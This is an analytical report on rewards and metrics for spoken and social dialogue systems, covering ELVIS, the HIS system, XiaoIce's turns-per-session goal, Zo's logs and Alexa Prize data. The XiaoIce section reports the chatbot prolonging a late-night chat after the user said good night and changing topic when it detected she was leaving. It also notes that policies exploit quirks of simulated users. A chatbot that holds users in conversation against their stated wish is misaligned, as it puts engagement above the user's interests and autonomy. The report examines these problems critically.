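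In the dialogue that Young and colleagues present as typical, the system misrecognizes about 15% of what the user says. The user asks for a restaurant, and the system asks whether they want a hotel. The user says they want a restaurant, but the system asks about the hotel again. It then offers a choice between the two, checks the answer, and checks once more that the user wants Russian food. It recommends a restaurant, the Siberian Tiger, in its seventh turn.

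The system lost five points for the five turns between the greeting and the recommendation. When it offered the choice, it assigned about equal probability to a hotel and a restaurant, so a guess would have failed about half the time and lost 10 points on average. A question that settles the matter for one point is worth asking. The user had to say "restaurant" four times and may have found the call tedious, but a better recognizer would remove these repair turns. A higher turn penalty would only have made the system more likely to guess.

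Policies with similar average rewards can succeed at different rates. In *Training and Evaluation of the HIS POMDP Dialogue System in Noise*, Gašić, Keizer and colleagues (2008) used the same system and the same reward, which they chose to encourage short, successful dialogues. They compared a handwritten policy with two learned ones, one trained without recognition errors and the other trained with more and more of them. Average rewards were broadly similar, but at high error rates the policy trained with errors succeeded significantly more often. Under this reward, taking two more turns on average cancels out a success rate that is ten percentage points higher. A team that looked only at average reward would have had little reason to prefer the policy trained with errors.

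Gašić and colleagues looked at success separately and chose the more successful policy for a trial with people. They asked 36 volunteers to imagine they were tourists in an invented town and find places to eat, drink or stay, with different levels of noise in their headphones. Across 432 dialogues, the trained system did significantly better than an older one that acted only on its best guess about the user's request.

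Some of the volunteers' tasks had no solution, because no venue in the database met every condition. A turn penalty could easily teach a system to give up on such callers. Gašić and colleagues had built the simulated user to relax its demands when nothing matched, so the system could learn to negotiate by suggesting alternatives. If the simulated user had insisted on its original conditions, no question could have raised the chance of success above zero, and the best policy would have been to end the call at once. Whether a system learns to give up therefore depends partly on how patient and flexible the simulated user is.

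Real people may behave differently from a simulated user. A policy optimized against a simulated user can easily come to exploit that user's quirks, and then score very well in simulation but badly in a live service. With a simulated user that never hangs up in annoyance, for instance, repeated confirmations would seem less harmful than they are.

### ELVIS learns a longer call

Walker (2000), in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection*, trained ELVIS, the email-by-phone system from the PARADISE studies, with a reward fitted to callers' own satisfaction ratings using the PARADISE method. The fitted reward had no term for dialogue length.

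ELVIS had three kinds of choice to make:

- Who leads. Under system initiative, ELVIS tells callers what they can say and asks for one thing at a time. Under mixed initiative, it says that it has the mail and waits for a request. In Walker's examples, a caller who needs a message from Kim has to speak four times with system initiative and only twice with mixed initiative.
- How to summarize a folder. ELVIS can give both sender and subject, choose one of them to suit the context, or ask the caller which to use.
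- What to do when several messages match a request. ELVIS can list them and start reading the first, only list them, or list them and tell the caller what to say to choose one.

For training, 73 people made three calls each, which gave 219 dialogues. On each call they had to find two pieces of information, such as the place of a meeting and a phone number. ELVIS chose its strategies at random and then kept to them for the rest of the call, so as not to confuse people. Afterwards the callers filled in a survey that gave a satisfaction score between 8 and 40. The fitted formula was

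Performance = .27 · completion + .54 · recognition − .09 · interruptions + .15 · rejections

Completion is whether callers thought they had finished the task, and recognition is how well ELVIS understood them. Interruptions is the share of the dialogue in which callers talked over ELVIS, and rejections is the share in which ELVIS said it hadn't understood. The weight on rejections may be positive because the recognition score already takes them into account and counts them too heavily. The formula explained 39% of the variance in satisfaction and did about as well on calls that weren't used to fit it.

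Walker had recorded turns and elapsed time, but doubted that either would be useful for other systems, because the time a task takes depends on how hard it is. She used the formula's score for each dialogue as the final reward and set all intermediate rewards to zero, so ELVIS received no direct penalty for each turn. She reduced the record of the dialogue to 18 states so that ELVIS could learn from so few calls, which still allowed more than a million policies.

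The learned policy used system initiative and read the first matching message without being asked. It summarized messages by sender and subject early in the call and switched to the shorter, context-dependent summary later. Walker tested the policy with six new people, who made three calls each. She used the shorter summary throughout the test, because in normal use ELVIS would have no information on how far a caller had got with a task.

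| Average per call | Test of learned policy | All training calls | Training, system initiative | Training, mixed initiative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 31.7 | 27.5 | 28.9 | 25.0 |
| Task completion | .94 | .85 | .87 | .80 |
| Recognition score | .81 | .82 | .88 | .72 |
| User turns | 25.8 | 20.0 | 21.5 | 17.0 |
| System turns | 29.2 | 23.1 | 24.2 | 21.2 |
| Time in seconds | 369 | 312 | 339 | 296 |

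Calls under the learned policy lasted almost six user turns and nearly a minute longer than the training calls, and callers were more satisfied. Similarly, within the training calls, system initiative took more turns than mixed initiative, but callers liked it more, and ELVIS understood them much better when it had told them what to say.

With a reward of 20 for success and −1 per turn, ELVIS would instead have learned to favor mixed initiative. Calculated from average completion rates and system turns, mixed initiative scores −5.2 and system initiative −6.8. The learned policy, which had the most satisfied callers, scores lowest, at −10.4. Hanging up after one turn would have scored −1, better than any version of ELVIS. A designer would presumably have raised the reward for success, since these calls were long and contained two tasks each. But the reward would have had to be about 43 before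 system initiative's seven-point advantage in completion made up for its three extra system turns.

The test is small. The rise in satisfaction was only just significant (p = .047), and the 18 calls came from six people, each of whom probably gave similar ratings to their three calls. The strategies can't fully explain the longer calls, because the test calls were also longer than the training calls with system initiative. The new callers interrupted ELVIS about twice as often as the earlier ones and asked for help more, so differences between the two groups may explain the longer calls. The results are good evidence that callers can be happy with longer calls, but only weak evidence that this policy was the reason.

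Walker had argued since 1993 that low effort on its own makes a poor reward. The effort needed depends on the system, the subject and the task. Effort, completion and satisfaction can also change independently. Making callers confirm every utterance, for instance, lowers their satisfaction without necessarily helping them complete more tasks. Rewarding completion alone would not have worked for ELVIS, because callers could finish their tasks with any of its strategies, so the system would have had nothing to learn from. Rewarding satisfaction alone would overlook the need for an email system to help people get their email.

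She also lists reasons the learned policy might not last. All the callers were beginners, and people who used ELVIS every day might come to prefer taking the lead. The folders held only a few messages, so reading the first one was rarely a waste of time, and callers could interrupt if it was. A regular user with hundreds of messages might want much shorter calls.

### A music player that pays for every turn

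Rieser and Lemon fitted a reward to users' ratings too, for a music player that drivers control by voice and touchscreen, and length had a large weight in it. They had no working system to collect data from. Instead, six people secretly played the part of the system while 21 others drove in a simulator and asked for songs. Such a setup is called a Wizard-of-Oz experiment. Most of the users' ratings were lower after longer dialogues, which is unsurprising for people who were trying to drive. The fitted objective function was

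Task ease = −20.2 · dialogue length + 11.8 · task completion + 8.7 · multimodal score

Task ease is the average of two survey answers, one on whether the task was easy and one on whether users had trouble finding what they wanted. Length is measured in turns. The multimodal score reflects how much users liked how the system presented results by voice and on screen. The formula explained only 14% of the variance in the ratings.

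If completion counts as 0 or 1, these weights make the penalty for a single turn larger than the reward for finding the right song, so a system rewarded only for short dialogues and completion would do best to stop immediately. Rieser and Lemon's system also received a separate reward for the list of matching songs it had to present when it stopped asking questions. Lists on the screen scored best at about 15 songs, and spoken lists of four or more had negative scores. The database held 438 songs, so a system that answered too soon would have had to present far too many.

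The reward also penalized any detail that the system had heard but not confirmed, because each had a 30% chance of being wrong in training. At that error rate, confirming a detail would also be worthwhile under the usual convention, since it could raise the chance of success by up to 30 percentage points and needs to raise it by only five.

Walker describes a similar result from Levin and colleagues, who trained a travel system with a simulated user. The system learned not to search for flights until it had collected many of the traveler's requirements. In both systems, the designers had penalized premature answers heavily enough to justify asking more questions.

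Rieser and Lemon compared the policy learned over about 20,000 simulated dialogues with one that imitated the average human wizard. Seventeen people each carried out 12 tasks, half with each policy, while counting objects in a driving simulation.

| Average with real users | Imitated wizard | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | 5.9 | 5.1 |
| Songs shown on screen | 52.2 | 8.7 |
| Task ease (out of 7) | 4.8 | 5.5 |
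| Timing of results (out of 7) | 4.4 | 5.4 |

The learned policy was better on every measure here, but shorter dialogues probably weren't the main reason. It saved less than one turn, while it cut the lists on the screen by more than four fifths. The imitation of the wizards was also fairly easy to beat. Rieser and Lemon had found no pattern in when the wizards chose to present results, so the imitation presented them at random in 48% of cases and otherwise followed a handwritten rule. It sometimes answered far too early, and in simulation it once put 283 songs on the screen.

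The learned policy's dialogues could have been even shorter. People typed their requests in this test, so the only recognition errors came from spelling mistakes, but the system still confirmed what they wrote. It had learned to confirm when almost a third of its input might be wrong, and it had no way to learn that conditions had improved. Many of these confirmations added turns, although they would have been needed on a noisy line.

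Rieser and Lemon then refitted their formula to the ratings from this test, separately for each policy. Length still had a negative weight and presentation a positive one, and the fit was much better, explaining about half the variance in ratings. They conclude that the reward was relatively stable. But task completion dropped out of both formulas, because almost every task in the test had succeeded and a factor that hardly varies can't explain differences in ratings. If either formula were used to train the next system, it would still penalize every turn but would no longer reward getting the right song.

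## XiaoIce and Zo: long sessions as the goal of a social chatbot

Microsoft launched XiaoIce in China in May 2014 as a companion people could chat with in apps such as WeChat. Its persona was an 18-year-old girl, and versions under other names followed in Japan, the US, India and Indonesia. Zhou and colleagues, who worked on XiaoIce at Microsoft, report that it had 660 million active users by July 2018, but they count everyone who had subscribed. XiaoIce's designers wanted conversations to have as many turns as possible, unlike Rieser and Lemon, who deducted points from their music player for every turn.

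They measured success in conversation-turns per session (CPS), the average number of exchanges in a session. Shum and colleagues proposed it because a companion has no task to complete and therefore no success rate. The Turing test measures whether a machine can pass for a person, so it doesn't show whether anyone has formed a bond with the machine. Both papers state that a larger CPS means a more engaging chatbot. Neither compares CPS with satisfaction ratings from the same users, so the link between the two is an assumption.

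### A formal objective and a hand-built policy

In its formal description, XiaoIce is a Markov decision process, like the learned task systems, but with decisions at two levels. At each exchange, a top-level policy chooses a skill, such as casual chat, music or the weather, and that skill's own policy chooses the reply. In one conversation, the casual-chat skill first responds with sympathy to a user who is nervous about a singing competition. The music skill then brings up a pop star, another skill plays one of his songs, and a fourth offers a reminder to buy concert tickets. The stated objective is to find the policies and skills that maximize expected CPS.

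Unlike ELVIS, which learned from satisfaction scores, XiaoIce did not learn from session length. Its top-level policy is a collection of triggers, some of which are trained classifiers and others keyword rules. They send ordinary text to Core Chat, the general conversation component, and photos to a component that comments on images. Developers wrote the policies for most of the 230 skills by hand. Zhou and colleagues mention joint training with reinforcement learning only as future work, because it would require a model of what motivates people to converse.

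CPS influenced the design mainly through A/B tests, in which some users get a new component and others don't. The team usually compared the two groups on CPS and the number of active users.

| New component | Length of test | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Topic manager, which changes the subject when talk flags | One month | Core Chat CPS up 0.5 |
| Two further sources of replies | Two weeks | Core Chat CPS up 0.5 |
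| Comments on users' pictures | Not given | CPS doubled in dialogues with images |
| Empathy module, which tracks the user's mood and interests | Three months | No significant change in CPS; active users up from 0.5 to 5.1 million |

A team that looked only at CPS would have had no reason to keep the empathy module. Zhou and colleagues kept it and call it the most important feature of the sixth generation. They give no user figures for a version without the module, so some of the growth in users may have had other causes. Whatever the cause, the average session did not get longer as the number of users grew.

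The goal of keeping people talking also shaped the training data. Core Chat collects several hundred possible replies and ranks them with a model trained on examples that people scored from 0 to 2. A reply gets 0 if it is likely to end the conversation, 1 if it will probably keep it going and 2 if it is empathetic and likely to drive it forward. For a user with a stomach ache, a practical question about whether they have been drinking hot water scores 1, while an invitation to keep talking, "Come and talk to me, just distract yourself", scores 2. The ranking model therefore learned from people's guesses about what prolongs a chat.

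The team scored picture comments automatically by how often users followed them up, instead of relying on guesses. This was the closest XiaoIce came to training on continued conversation, which other chatbots' developers have done directly. Core Chat also took 70% of its replies from XiaoIce's earlier chats. Long sessions leave more material to reuse, so heavy users probably had a disproportionate influence on the replies everyone else got.

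### From five exchanges to 23

| Generation | Launch | CPS | Active users (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2014 | 5 | 2.9 |
| 2 | July 2014 | 7 | 5 |
| 3 | August 2015 | 19 | 20 |
| 4 | August 2016 | 23 | 150 |
| 5 | August 2017 | 23 | 500 |
| 6 | July 2018 | 23 | 660 |

Most of the growth came between the second and third generations, when XiaoIce gained images and voice and also launched in Japan. The table doesn't show how much each change contributed, and gains of half an exchange in the Core Chat tests are small next to a total rise of 18. After 2016 the average stopped rising, even though the fifth generation added a voice mode that, according to Zhou and colleagues, made sessions significantly longer. They explain that new task skills lowered CPS, offsetting the gains from better conversation. That may be right, but the average also came to include hundreds of millions of new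 users and two more countries.

Zhou and colleagues compare XiaoIce's average of 23 with 14.6 for chatbots in Amazon's Alexa Prize competition and 9 for conversations between people, which they measured themselves. The comparison with people is weak evidence about quality, because friends often message each other to arrange something, and settling it in nine exchanges doesn't make the conversation worse.

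The longest session in China ran to 7,151 exchanges over 29 hours and 33 minutes, or about one exchange every 15 seconds. The records were 2,791 exchanges in the US and 2,418 in Japan. The team checked that these users were people and not other bots. Shum and colleagues say such sessions demonstrate XiaoIce's value in people's daily lives. Zhou and colleagues also list them among the successes, but add that they set a 30-minute timeout on every session to protect users' health. That timeout would have split the Chinese session into about 60 pieces of roughly 120 exchanges each. The designers had evidently concluded that a session could be too long for the user, and because CPS does not measure when that happens, they had to impose the limit separately.

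The timeout doesn't help when a user is trying to leave a shorter session. Both papers include a conversation of 34 exchanges that began around half past midnight. A user waiting for a late train told XiaoIce that she was exhausted and said good night, and XiaoIce replied that it wasn't sleepy yet. She said goodbye in the fourth exchange. In the seventh she said good night again, "seriously", and XiaoIce answered that it was almost time to say good morning. It then asked whether she was ever lonely, and they went on to talk about love and her past relationships.

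Zhou and colleagues describe this as a conversation that helped her regain her confidence after a breakup. She returned of her own accord after the first goodbye to say that she was glad of the company, and XiaoIce had itself suggested going to bed. She surely wanted some of those exchanges, but the log can't show how many, and a designer who counts exchanges has no reason to find out. According to Zhou and colleagues, XiaoIce changed the subject in the singing-competition chat because it had detected that the user was about to leave. The signs were the remarks "Ah! Boring" and "Okay, I am going to bed".

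### Length as cost and benefit in one system

Zhou and colleagues admit that bland prompts like "what do you mean?" can lengthen a session, as mentioned earlier, and that skills for completing tasks often lower CPS in the short run because they help users finish sooner. XiaoIce could control household devices, answer questions and report the weather, so a user could have both the railway call and the evening chat from the beginning of this account with the same chatbot on the same day.

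A single average is a poor measure when a chatbot handles both chats and tasks. Suppose someone has ten chats a month with XiaoIce, each 30 exchanges long, for a CPS of 30. XiaoIce then gains the ability to control the lights, and the person adds ten requests of two exchanges each. CPS falls to 16, even though the chats are as long as before and the lights work. A designer could raise CPS again by making each lighting request take more exchanges, but the lights would then be harder to use.

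XiaoIce's task skills sometimes add exchanges. When asked about the weather in Beijing, it gives the forecast and then recommends an outing. After dimming the bedroom lights, it checks whether the user is happy with them. Either could be good service, and checking the lights may save a second request. When Core Chat finds no valid reply, it can fall back on something similar to a bland prompt, "Hmmm, difficult to say. What do you think?" The designers chose this over "I don't know" to keep the conversation going.

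The team did not judge individual skills by CPS because, as Zhou and colleagues explain, a single skill was unlikely to change it much. CPS would also have counted against skills that finished a task in few turns. The team first tested a skill in a laboratory, where it could measure task completion, turns and users' ratings. After release, it monitored how many people used the skill and how often, and could withdraw it based on the results.

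### What averaging over months can catch

To address both problems, the designers optimized *expected* CPS, estimated by averaging sessions from millions of active users, typically over one to six months. They say this removes many ways of gaming the metric. They expect users to tire of bland replies, and they expect useful skills to strengthen the bond with XiaoIce enough to make up for the exchanges those skills save.

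Whether CPS reveals a problem with bland replies depends on whether users react by shortening their sessions or by quitting. Suppose 100 users each hold ten sessions a month of 20 exchanges. An update pads the sessions to 25 exchanges, and after a month half the users are fed up. If they still hold ten sessions a month but leave each one after five exchanges, CPS over the six months following the update falls from 20 to 16.7, and the team can see its mistake. If they quit, the average includes only the 25-exchange sessions, so CPS over the same six months is 25. The update then looks like a success, although the total number of exchanges has fallen by 27%.

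So a long-term average penalizes replies that make people cut their visits short, but it can miss replies that drive them away for good. The team also monitored the number of active users, which should show when people quit, provided that it falls when they do. A count of subscribers, such as the 660 million, falls only if people unsubscribe. *Neural Approaches to Conversational Information Retrieval* (2022) draws a comparison with information systems, where turns per session indicate short-term engagement and sessions per user indicate long-term engagement. Zhou and colleagues don't report sessions per user, which would have made their defense much easier to check.

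Averaging over active users also gives the most weight to people who like XiaoIce. One user in the paper had reached a 71st session after about nine weeks. If the team pooled all sessions, that user counted 71 times as much as someone who tried XiaoIce only once. Suppose a quarter of newcomers leave after one session of five exchanges, and the others each hold ten sessions of 23 exchanges. The average over all sessions is still 22.4 exchanges, so losing a quarter of newcomers after one session barely lowers it.

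Dependence is harder to detect than padding, because a dependent user has long sessions and keeps coming back. The user with 71 sessions started by asking what XiaoIce could do. After seven weeks he was talking to it almost every day, and two weeks later it was his first choice whenever he needed someone to talk to. Zhou and colleagues present this as a success, which it may have been. But the record would be the same if he had been gradually giving up on his friends, and averaging over six months instead of one would only make the result look better.

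The XiaoIce team warns that because XiaoIce's personality is more perfect than any person's, users might form unrealistic expectations of people and become addicted. It also asks whether a user should stay in control if she is isolating herself by talking only to XiaoIce. Its remedies include the timeout, a suggestion to go to bed when someone starts a long conversation at two in the morning, and making clear that XiaoIce is a machine. None of these changes the team's goal of maximizing CPS. To find out whether a high CPS reflected dependence, the team would have had to ask users whether they wished they had talked less, or whether they were seeing less of other people.

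Chinese rules that took effect in July 2026 forbid chatbot platforms to foster unhealthy emotional dependence that erodes real-world relationships, according to The Straits Times' *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules*. In response, ByteDance and Alibaba announced that they would end features that let users create companions in their main chatbots. Long sessions and loyal users would hardly show that a provider complies with these rules.

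### Who stayed and who came back to Zo

Logs from Zo, a North American chatbot built on XiaoIce's technology, show in more detail how individual people behind such averages used a social chatbot. Microsoft ran Zo from late 2016 to 2019 with the persona of a 21-year-old woman. In *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor*, Brinkman and Grudin (2024) studied the complete logs of 2,000 people, 500 from each of four chat services. Their team chose these people to cover a wide range of behavior. They counted exchanges the way this report does and started a new session after the user had been silent for more than 30 minutes. Three to seven judges read each log and decided what the person mainly wanted from Zo.

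About a quarter had tried Zo only briefly, and Brinkman and Grudin left them out of the comparison of motives. The table shows some of the other groups. Friendship and girlfriend users are subgroups of two larger categories.

| Main motive | Exchanges per session | Sessions per person |
|---|---|---|
| Using games and other skills | 7.5 | 3.3 |
| Abusing Zo | 12.3 | 4.6 |
| Conversation | 17.7 | 4.0 |
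| Trolling | 18.9 | 4.7 |
| Testing what Zo could do | 21.1 | 3.4 |
| Friendship | 22.8 | 12.2 |
| Treating Zo as a girlfriend | 40.4 | 10.2 |

Trolls, who wanted to trick Zo into saying something that would embarrass Microsoft, had more sessions than people who came for conversation, and slightly longer ones. Some abusive users kept cursing during timeouts, when Zo had stopped responding, and Brinkman and Grudin say that these users' engagement seemed unrelated to anything Zo could do. A company that rewarded session length would credit its chatbot for all of these sessions, and a chatbot that was easier to provoke might well score higher.

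The figures for skills are also weak evidence against Zhou and colleagues' claim that skills make up for their short sessions in the long run. Zo's developers had expected games to bring people back, but people who came mainly for skills returned least of all the groups in the table. The evidence is weak because Zo's skills were largely games, while XiaoIce could also control household devices. Brinkman and Grudin add that people who were already less attracted to Zo may have turned to the games.

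Friendship and girlfriend users had both long sessions and many of them. But the 10% of users with the most sessions had fewer exchanges per session, and the 10% with the longest sessions had fewer sessions. If long conversations discouraged people from returning, maximizing CPS would undermine the long-term relationships that XiaoIce's designers wanted. Brinkman and Grudin raise this possibility but warn that correlations can't show whether it is true.

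Long sessions could plausibly discourage people from returning. Zo kept no memory between sessions, so someone who had confided in it at length found the next day that it had no record of the conversation. The effect might be weaker for XiaoIce, which kept profiles of its users. But the cause could also run the other way, since people who expect to be back tomorrow have less reason to keep talking tonight. Or length and return visits may both depend on the person. Whatever Zo says, someone who chats on a daily bus ride will have many short sessions, and someone who is bored on one free evening will have a single long one.

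Part of the pattern could come from averaging. If every session lasted either five or 35 exchanges with equal probability, and length had no effect on whether anyone returned, half of the people with only one session would average 35 exchanges. Fewer than one in a thousand of those with ten sessions would. A list of users with the longest average sessions would therefore consist mostly of people who hardly ever came back, even though the long sessions had not kept them away.

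The rule for separating sessions also favors long conversations over frequent short ones. A user who sends Zo a message every 40 minutes all afternoon has many sessions of one exchange, while a user who sends the same messages in a row has one long session. To learn whether longer conversations reduce return visits, a designer would have to lengthen conversations for a randomly chosen group of users and count how many users in that group and in the rest came back.

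### After Microsoft

XiaoIce outlasted Zo, but in July 2020 Microsoft announced that it would turn XiaoIce into an independent company and keep a stake, in a statement carried by Synced's *Microsoft Will Divest XiaoIce as an Independent Business* (2020). Two of the people who had proposed CPS took charge, Harry Shum as chairman and Li Di as chief executive. Caixin's *Microsoft Spins Off ‘Sassy’ Chinese Chatbot With Harry Shum at Helm* (2020) reported that the move would cut the staff by two thirds.

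The company then largely missed the boom in large language models. In an interview, 凤凰网科技's *独家对话“小冰之父* (2026), Li says that the main shareholder stopped the team from training large models in China in 2023, when it still had 100 million yuan in the bank, and that he later lost a struggle for control and had to leave. At the end of 2025 he introduced a new AI company, Nextie. He now recommends judging such a business mainly by the cost of its GPUs, the chips that run the models, relative to its revenue. By that measure, an extra exchange counts against the company unless it brings in money.

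## The Alexa Prize: a twenty-minute target checked against user ratings

XiaoIce's designers assumed that people liked long sessions. Amazon's Alexa Prize, a competition that began in 2016, produced data to check this. University teams built social chatbots for Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, and anyone who asked an Alexa device for a chat reached one of the bots at random, without learning which university had built it. Users could stop whenever they liked. Amazon recorded how long each conversation lasted and then asked the user to rate it from 1 to 5.

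Random assignment makes comparisons between bots fair, since no team could attract the most talkative users. But users decided for themselves how long to stay, so comparisons between short and long conversations with the same bot can still be biased.

*Advancing Open Domain Dialog* (Johnston, Flagg and colleagues, 2023) gives the goal of the Alexa Prize as a coherent and engaging conversation of at least 20 minutes with a rating of 4 out of 5. In the final, Amazon required an overall score of at least 4.0 from a panel of judges, and at least two thirds of the judges' conversations with the bot had to stay coherent and engaging for 20 minutes. The first team to meet both requirements would win a $1 million research grant for its university. A bot could not win the grant on length alone, so padding its conversations would not help if that lowered the judges' score below 4.

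Most people talked for far less than twenty minutes. *Neural Generation Meets Real People* (Paranjape, See and colleagues, 2020) reports a median conversation of 2 minutes 16 seconds with Stanford's Chirpy Cardinal, a finalist in the third round. One conversation in ten lasted longer than about 13 minutes.

In 2021 Alexa asked users, "how interested are you in talking to this socialbot again?" Someone who enjoyed a 20-minute conversation but had heard everything the bot could tell them might reasonably give a low rating, while someone called away after two minutes might give a 5. The ratings therefore reflect interest in returning more than satisfaction with the conversation. Most users gave no rating.

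### Athena's ratings and lengths

The fullest analysis concerns Athena, a bot from the University of California, Santa Cruz. In *Modeling Performance in Open-Domain Dialogue with PARADISE*, Walker, Harmon and colleagues (2021) applied the method Walker had helped develop for phone systems to about 32,000 rated conversations. The correlation between length and rating was only .134, though they had expected a strong one. Length and rating therefore share less than 2% of their variance.

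In *Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation*, Shalyminov, Dušek and Lemon (2018) reported almost the same figure for an earlier bot, Alana, Heriot-Watt University's 2017 finalist. Both teams also looked for remarks in which users praised the bot or complained about it.

| Correlation between | Alana | Athena |
|---|---|---|
| Rating and length | .11 | .134 |
| Rating and praise | .11 | .068 |
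| Rating and complaints | .04 | −.074 |
| Length and praise | .67 | .216 |
| Length and complaints | .49 | .022 |

Both teams were encouraged by the link between length and praise. For Alana the link means little, because Shalyminov and colleagues counted the turns that contained praise, and a longer conversation gives users more turns in which to praise or complain. Athena's figures are better evidence, since length correlated with compliments and hardly at all with complaints. Even so, a correlation of .216 leaves more than 95% of the variance in length unexplained.

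Walker and colleagues then trained models to predict ratings and length from features of the conversation, such as its topics, the kinds of remarks users made and how many words they usually said. They left out conversations of fewer than five exchanges, because Athena needed about four to greet people and ask their names. The remaining conversations averaged 23.7 exchanges, close to XiaoIce's average of 23. The best model for ratings explained about 13.6% of the variance. The best model for length that used only features available to any such bot explained 86.5%.

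They therefore suggest that length may be the more reliable measure for training a dialogue system. They add that length is less subjective, because users are volunteers who talk at length only if the conversation engages them.

### Easy to predict, but not the same as satisfaction

A measure can be easy to predict and still be a poor measure of satisfaction. For example, a model could probably predict very accurately how many words Athena spoke, but that number wouldn't show how much people liked it. Ratings may be hard to predict because users are inconsistent, or because their satisfaction depends on things a transcript leaves out. Either problem would make ratings difficult to train on, but it wouldn't make length a good training signal.

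In Walker and colleagues' own results, however, predictions from their best rating model correlated with users' actual ratings at .370, while actual conversation length correlated with them at .134. A designer who wants higher ratings would therefore learn more from the model's predictions, though they are poor, than from the exact length.

Noise in the ratings could make their correlation with length look weaker than it is, but only to a limited extent. If the model can explain 13.5% of the variance in ratings, at least that much isn't noise. If all the rest is noise, and the noise is unrelated to length, the correlation between length and the part of the rating that isn't noise would be .134 / √.135, or about .36. Even at that upper limit, length would leave 87% of the variance in that part unexplained.

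The figure for length may also be inflated. To keep the models from counting exchanges, Walker and colleagues used shares and medians as features, but a share can still reveal the length. One compliment in 20 exchanges is a share of 5%, and one in 40 is 2.5%, so a flexible model could infer long conversations from small shares. Walker and colleagues checked for leaks by removing a few features at a time, and the fit held up fairly well. If many features leak the length, though, removing a few wouldn't stop the leak. A linear model explained only 18% of the variance in length from the same features that gave the best model 86%. Either real interactions between the features or a leak could explain that gap.

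A bot also has to choose its next response before the conversation is over. When Walker and colleagues gave their models only the first ten exchanges, the best model explained 28% of the variance in conversation length, measured in bands of ten exchanges.

Better evidence for training on length comes from Alana. Several programs inside Alana each generated a reply, and a ranking model selected one. Shalyminov and colleagues trained one version of this ranker on replies from highly rated and poorly rated conversations, and another on replies from long and short ones. They tested both on about 25,000 replies that users had followed with remarks such as "that was interesting". Each version had to rank each of these replies above one drawn at random from the data.

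With 500,000 training examples each, the version trained on ratings chose correctly 84.7% of the time and the version trained on length 82.4%. A handwritten scoring rule was right 47.8% of the time, slightly worse than chance. But users had rated only about half of the conversations, while every conversation has a length, so the length version had more data to train on. With up to a million examples, it reached 87% and overtook the rating version.

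This advantage could be decisive for a team with few ratings. But the test was easy, because a random reply from another conversation is often a poor fit, while a live ranker has to choose among several replies that might all be reasonable. Shalyminov and colleagues don't report whether people who talked to the length-trained version rated it higher. Length also worked as a signal after they had removed quiz games and the longest 5% of conversations, some of which were long only because users kept repeating themselves.

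### Two conversations of 41 exchanges

Walker and colleagues print excerpts from two conversations with Athena that each lasted 41 exchanges. One user rated their conversation 5, and the other rated theirs 1.

In the first, Athena and the user spend 13 exchanges on comic books. The user likes Captain Marvel because she is empowering, reads about one comic a week and has seen all the Marvel movies. Athena offers some trivia about Thor that the user hadn't known. The user finds it funny when Athena points out that "DC Comics" means "Detective Comics Comics".

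The excerpt from the second conversation covers its last five exchanges, which are about movies. Athena asks whether the user has seen any of Eddie Murphy's films, then whether they have seen *Black Panther*, and the user says no both times. Athena then explains that Scarlett Johansson dyed her hair red to get a part, and the user says, "I don't care." Athena asks for an opinion of two actors in *Black Panther*, even though the user hasn't seen it. The user doesn't care about that either, and Athena moves on to the director.

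A reward for length would give these two conversations the same score. In the excerpts, the exchanges about comics look wanted and those about movies look added. The difference is easy to find in the transcript, because the first user gives full answers and the second gives short refusals. The general appeal of the topics doesn't explain it, since movies came first in the team's ranking of Athena's topics and comic books were among the lower ones.

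Both users were students at the team's university, because the competition's rules didn't allow teams to publish real users' conversations. The second student may have kept going out of a sense of duty that a member of the public wouldn't have felt, so we can't tell from this pair how often people stay in conversations they dislike. The pair does show that users can have opposite opinions of conversations that both last 41 exchanges, and the weak correlation across the other conversations suggests that this wasn't a fluke.

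### Between bots and within one bot

Amazon had earlier reported a much stronger link. In *On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems*, Venkatesh, Khatri and colleagues (2018) found a correlation of .81 between median duration and users' ratings in the first round. They concluded that longer conversations are more likely to get high ratings.

The two results are less contradictory than they look because they apparently compare different things. A median duration belongs to a bot, so the .81 apparently compares the averages of the competing bots, of which there were about 16, while the .134 compares single conversations with one bot. Individual ratings in the first round had a standard deviation of 1.5 stars, whereas shortly before the final the average was 3.16 for all bots and 3.35 for the three finalists. One person's rating depends heavily on mood and generosity, but these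 effects cancel out over thousands of conversations and leave the quality of the bot. A bot that understands people better will probably both keep them talking longer and please them more. Like the formulas for phone systems, median duration is therefore more useful for choosing between finished bots than for learning from single conversations.

Neither correlation shows what happens when someone deliberately makes conversations longer. Venkatesh and colleagues acknowledge that misunderstandings can also add turns, but they judged the effect negligible after looking at a random sample of conversations.

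Paranjape and colleagues plotted Chirpy Cardinal's user ratings against the number of turns and found that ratings rose at first and eventually fell. They suggest that the bot had limited content, so users grew dissatisfied once the experience was no longer new. The timing of the question may also contribute, because users gave their rating after deciding to stop, which in a long conversation may have been just after the bot ran out of interesting things to say.

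A reward that adds the same amount for every turn would still favor longer conversations past the length where ratings peak. It might not help before the peak either, because the rise in ratings could simply reflect people who disliked the bot and left early, and making them stay longer wouldn't have made them like it.

Asking users whether they want another exchange is more direct than counting turns, though the question itself adds an exchange. Paranjape and colleagues did this in one part of their bot, Chirpy Cardinal. They compared three ways of responding to a user's likes and dislikes, then had the bot ask whether the user would like to go on sharing opinions. About 59% said yes both when the bot had always agreed with them and when it had disagreed after hearing their reasons. When it had disagreed first and then let them change its mind, 53% said yes.

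### Making conversations longer on purpose

The Czech Technical University's team tested the effect of extra turns directly in 2018 with its bot Alquist, which Pichl, Marek and colleagues (2020) describe in *Alquist 2.0*. Half of the users got an opening that covered their name, how they were and their hobbies. For the other half, the team added questions about family, vacation plans, work, pets and whether they had tried the other bots. The team expected the longer opening to produce longer conversations.

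| | Three topics | Eight topics |
|---|---|---|
| Rated conversations | 906 | 883 |
| Average rating | 3.03 | 3.01 |
| Median duration | 2:54 | 2:55 |
| 90th percentile of duration | 13:18 | 13:18 |
| Average number of turns | 13.1 | 13.1 |

The longer opening made no visible difference to the length of conversations, and the team went back to three topics. Either many users left before they reached the extra questions, or the questions replaced something else they would have talked about. People seem to have had a certain amount of time for Alquist, and more small talk at the start didn't increase it.

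The ratings are slightly less conclusive. With a standard deviation of about 1.5 stars, as in the first round, a test of this size could easily miss a real difference of a tenth of a star. The extra questions also weren't bad. A user with a new puppy may have been glad to be asked about pets, so the result doesn't show that people tolerate padding they find annoying.

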